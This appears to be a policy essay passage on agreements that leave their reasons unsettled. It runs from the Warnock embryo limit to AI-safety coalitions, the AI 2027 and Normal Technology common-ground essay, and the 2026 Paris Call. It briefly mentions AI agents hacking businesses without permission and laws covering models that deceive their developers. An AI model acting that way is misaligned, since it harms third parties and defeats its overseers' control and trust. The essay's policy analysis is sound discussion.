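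In its report, the committee addressed how people ought to treat embryos but declined to say when a human being becomes a person. It recommended letting licensed researchers study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime to continue for longer. At about 14 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks out where the body will form, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. Someone who cared about individuality could therefore accept the limit because no single individual existed before it, someone who cared about suffering because the embryo had no nervous system, and a scientist because it left time for research on infertility.

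Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos, but Parliament made the 14-day limit law in 1990, and other countries copied it. Warnock liked the limit partly because everyone can count to 14. An inspector could enforce it without having a view on whether embryos have souls.

For about three decades the limit also didn't restrict research in practice, because scientists could not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and had to stop because of the limit. Scientists then pressed for more time, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. The proposal brought back the old question, because people who had accepted 14 days on account of the primitive streak had no reason to accept 28, while those who had seen 14 as a reasonable compromise could consider another one.

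### When to leave the reasons alone

In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the split between people who study AI's present harms and people who study its long-term dangers. They feared that politicians would treat the two groups as rival lobbies and ignore both. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement made sense when both sides cared about an urgent practical problem, and either their underlying disagreement seemed unlikely to end soon or there was too little time to work through it.

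Disinformation was one of Stix and Maas's examples. A critic of present harms and someone worried about catastrophe could support the same rules against faked videos. The critic wants to stop the videos because they can damage an election this year, while the other person worries that a society that can't agree on basic facts would respond badly to an emergency. Stix and Maas also suggested joint work on military AI, on the publication of research that people could misuse, and on technology that manipulates people without their knowledge.

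Stix and Maas took encouragement from the campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Technical and social scientists kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty. Stix and Maas treated nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel between two leading scientists in 2003 reduced that field to a caricature. But they chose these cases as illustrations, and the superpowers had their own reasons for limiting expensive missile defences, so the cases can't show how much unity among experts usually achieves.

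Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. Unless someone has examined the reasons behind an agreement, nobody knows which new development will break it. An early agreement on one policy may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. And anyone who recommends such an agreement has already taken a position on how urgent AI policy is and whether arguments about it can be settled, both of which are disputed.

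They thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development" rather than a specific measure, such as a certificate that a product can get only by passing three named tests. The parties would have stopped arguing about principles but still have no policy. In Sunstein's terms, their agreement would be incompletely specified, when they had set out to make one that was only incompletely theorized.

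The first condition seems to hold for the argument about extinction, since eight weeks of organised debate barely changed the forecasters' views. It is less clear whether it holds for the disagreement over what kind of problem AI safety is, because far fewer people have tried to resolve that in an organised way.

### A list that both camps could support

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) proposed specific policies for the United States. Arnold and Toner, who worked at Georgetown's CSET, wrote that "doomers" and "ethicists" were attacking each other while technology companies prepared to oppose any practical controls. A manifesto popular in Silicon Valley had already listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

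Their list has six parts, and some of it has since become law:

| Policy | What Arnold and Toner wanted | What lawmakers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Better pay, faster hiring and properly funded agencies | New York's law on advanced models provides for an office to oversee their developers |
| Measurement | Reproducible tests of what AI can do and how dangerous it is | Governments have mostly funded testing institutes rather than passed laws |
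| Independent audits | Certificates for AI that federal agencies buy, and a public body to supervise the auditors | California removed audits from SB 53, and the EU's AI Act accepts developers' own tests of general-purpose models |
| Incident tracking | A public system with powers to investigate | California, New York and the EU require developers to report serious incidents |
| Disclosure | Information on training data, internal tests and risk management | California, New York and the EU each require some of this |
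| Liability | Developers pay for damage from unreasonably risky AI | The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, including AI |

The EU's AI Act came into force a few weeks before the article appeared, although its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. California's law grew out of a veto and an expert report. So the table shows that these policies were achievable, but it gives little support to Arnold and Toner's claim that an alliance of doomers and ethicists would achieve them. Lawmakers have gone furthest in requiring companies to provide information, and less far in requiring audits, which would let an outsider judge the company.

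Laws on incident reporting show that a joint campaign can succeed while doing little for one of the allies. In California, developers must report events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The European definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI system unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their race, it could therefore count as a serious incident in Europe but almost certainly not in California. The two camps could have campaigned together for incident reporting, and both laws provide for it, but the ethicists would have got very little from California's.

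The liability directive has a similar gap. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it helps someone hurt by a faulty machine more than someone treated unfairly by a working one. Arnold and Toner were probably right that both camps want developers to pay for harm, but the camps would still have to agree on which harms.

### Two days looking for a disagreement

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop whose participants included Thomas Larsen (a co-author of *AI 2027*), Sayash Kapoor (a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*) and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Participants spent two days looking for a near-term question on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to everyone's surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted an essay on what the two sides had in common, and Larsen, Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Arvind Narayanan revised it. Asterisk published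 the essay that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

It contains eleven points. The first five are mainly forecasts:

1. Until "strong AGI" exists, AI will be a normal technology. (The essay uses this term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply.)
2. Strong AGI in the near future would not be a normal technology.
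3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
5. AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The other six are mostly about what to do:

6. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
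7. Today's AI must not have independent control of critical systems.
8. Developers should be open about safety, independent auditors should check their systems, and whistleblowers need better protection.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret burst of rapid self-improvement would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

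The agreement on forecasts is looser than it looks. Some of the agreed points are only that something is possible, or that none of the contributors would be very surprised by it, and such claims can hardly turn out wrong. All the contributors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but those from *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo saw an even chance of strong AGI by 2030. Someone who puts the chance of something at 45% and someone who puts it at 1% can both say that it probably won't happen, although they would make very different plans.

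### The shared forecasts in 2026

The forecast about benchmarks has done well. It included Narayanan and Kapoor's reservation that the benchmarks don't measure what people assume. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI said in February 2026 that a popular version of one of the tests named in the essay had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers.

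The essay's forecast for AI before strong AGI has proved less accurate. It describes a tool that can't work on its own for long periods, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* mentions that AI agents have hacked other businesses without permission and can now carry out sophisticated plans over time. The contributors could reply that they also forecast that people would still do most jobs, which remains true.

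One shared forecast has failed. The contributors expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October, a Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model did this without human input. BetaKit describes recent months as bringing a decade's worth of progress in mathematics.

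The contributors may have been thinking of laboratory science, where someone has to run an experiment and wait. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without feedback from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for such feedback limits AI's progress, so their theory implies that mathematics should be one of the subjects where AI advances fastest. But the essay made no exception for mathematics. Since both sides made the mistake, it gives no reason to prefer either theory. It does show that a forecast can be wrong even when opponents agree on it. Readers might have trusted this one more than the others because people who disagree about nearly everything else had signed it.

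### Do the policies need the forecasts?

The contributors presented their policies as sensible in any future, and most of them still make sense even though the forecast failed. The case for keeping AI out of control of power stations or nuclear weapons is that nobody can yet confirm that a system is aligned, and faster progress in mathematics doesn't change that. Openness, audits, government expertise and monitoring for secret self-improvement all become more useful when AI improves unexpectedly, whichever theory one holds. The two sides expect different results from self-improvement, but both would want to know that it had started.

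Support for AI's spread through the economy depends more on the forecasts. The essay predicted that industries would hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable. Someone who welcomed this might feel differently about agents that break into other companies. They would still have a reason to welcome AI's spread, since defenders also need practice with AI to stop such attacks.

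The two sides haven't agreed on how much any of this is worth. Suppose an audit would delay a new model for six months, and the model would help doctors diagnose rare diseases. An *AI 2027* author who thinks the next model could start a runaway process might accept the delay at once. Narayanan and Kapoor might want to know what the audit would find that a week of testing wouldn't. Both sides could endorse the statement "Independent auditors should regularly evaluate the safety of AI systems" and still disagree about whether to wait.

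They would also divide a research budget differently. Both sides want research on alignment and on other ways to control AI. But *AI 2027* predicts that the other methods will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect to rely on them.

None of the eleven points concerns discrimination or who should own the most powerful systems. The essay brings together people with opposed expectations who share most of the technical reading of AI safety. Arnold and Toner's list is a better test of whether agreement on measures can also connect the technical reading with the philosophical one, and the results are mixed.

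### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. Six governments and ten AI companies signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the governments as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

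The signatories could support the declaration for different reasons. A government could sign to protect its power grid from hackers, a company to get predictable rules, and Yoshua Bengio's research group LawZero because Bengio fears losing control of AI. Nobody had to say which reason mattered most. In this respect the declaration resembles an incompletely theorized agreement, but such an agreement also requires the parties to agree on a measure.

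The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains a few fairly definite commitments. Developers promised to disclose the abilities, limits and known risks of their models, and to have a way of shutting down any model within their control, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. The signatories agreed to share information about incidents and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

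Outside testing appears in two paragraphs. In the one that binds everyone, the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In the one that binds developers, the companies agree to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing practice is to let no outsider examine its models could argue that it is keeping this promise.

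Even the official copies of the declaration differ. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the matters on which participants agreed that results were urgent. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The omission would matter in a treaty, because verification in arms control means checking that the other parties keep their promises. Here, someone most likely published a slightly different draft.

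Accounts also differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine countries, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. All three attended, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, so the Dutch government may have confused participants with signatories. Japan, at least, decided not to join for the time being. Its chief cabinet secretary said it was too early to commit to a particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

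### Was vagueness the price?

The wording suggests that getting signatures depended at least partly on vagueness. The most heavily qualified sentence is the one that would have placed a burden on companies. Another passage describes the danger of people removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download, then immediately adds that such models have benefits worth preserving. It seems to have been written so that companies such as Hugging Face and Mistral, which release models in this way, could sign it.

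But vagueness doesn't reliably attract signatures. Britain refused to sign the February 2025 summit statement partly because it found the text too vague, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports. Japan thought the 2026 text committed it to too much. The vague wording failed to win over the two countries and two of the companies whose signatures would have mattered most. Some signatories would probably have accepted a stricter text. Three weeks later, Amodei published a plan that would make outside testing compulsory. If all ten companies had held out for his version, fewer parties might have signed, but they might have made a promise that someone could check.

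Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had no objection to the contents of the declaration, but that voluntary standards had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow them up. A defender could reply that regulators need something to work from, and that the signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format. If they do, the public will be able to compare models in a way it can't now. The declaration was less than a month old in early December, so it is too soon to know whether they will.

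For now, the Paris Call is mostly an incompletely specified agreement. Its signatories agree on the principle that somebody independent should test powerful models, but they haven't settled who should do it, when or how thoroughly. The Warnock Committee did the opposite when it set a limit in days for embryo research and avoided the question of principle.

### What an audit has to include

The housing department from earlier shows what happens when a measure is only partly specified. Suppose the engineer and the tenants' adviser agree that no AI model may rank applicants until it passes an independent audit. The engineer wants to catch faults before they affect anybody, and the adviser wants to expose unfair treatment. They campaign together and win, and the department then has to write a contract for the auditor.

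| Question | Engineer's answer | Adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | The model's answers to a set of test cases | The model, its past rankings and how staff use them |
| Who reads the report? | The department and the developer | The applicants as well |
| What happens if the model fails? | The developer fixes the fault | The department stops using the model |

Both agreed honestly, but each interpreted "audit" according to their own reasons for wanting one. A laboratory inspector can apply a 14-day limit without knowing why it exists, but an auditor who doesn't know what the audit is for can't decide what to examine. If the parties don't specify the purpose, the official who drafts the contract will choose one, probably whichever is cheapest for the department.

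They could avoid this by agreeing on the contract rather than the word. The contract could require the auditor to repeat the joint test of how the model ranks people with irregular work, publish the results, and suspend the model if their average fall in rank passed the agreed limit. The adviser can support this because it exposes unfairness, and the engineer because it's a clear test that a good model can pass, even if they disagree about what makes a ranking fair. Precise terms can still lose supporters. The engineer might refuse to publish the results, for example, but it is better for the alliance to fail before the campaign than after it.

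An agreement on exact terms can still break down later. If the audits cost ten times as much as expected, the engineer may decide that they aren't worth it, while the adviser would pay any price to stop discrimination. Or the department might replace its model with one that decides whom to interview without ranking applicants, so the agreed test no longer applies. The parties would then have to argue about what the audit was for, just as the British had to ask what the 14-day limit was for once embryos could survive that long. They can prepare by setting a date to review the terms and naming someone to interpret them in the meantime.

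Arnold and Toner's proposed supervisor for AI auditors could do that job on a national scale. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The two camps would fight over who sat on an AI board and whether its audits had to cover discrimination. But the board could give a ruling, and everyone would know what an audit required until the ruling was changed. The signatories of the Paris Call have no such body, so each company can decide what counts as an independent evaluation.
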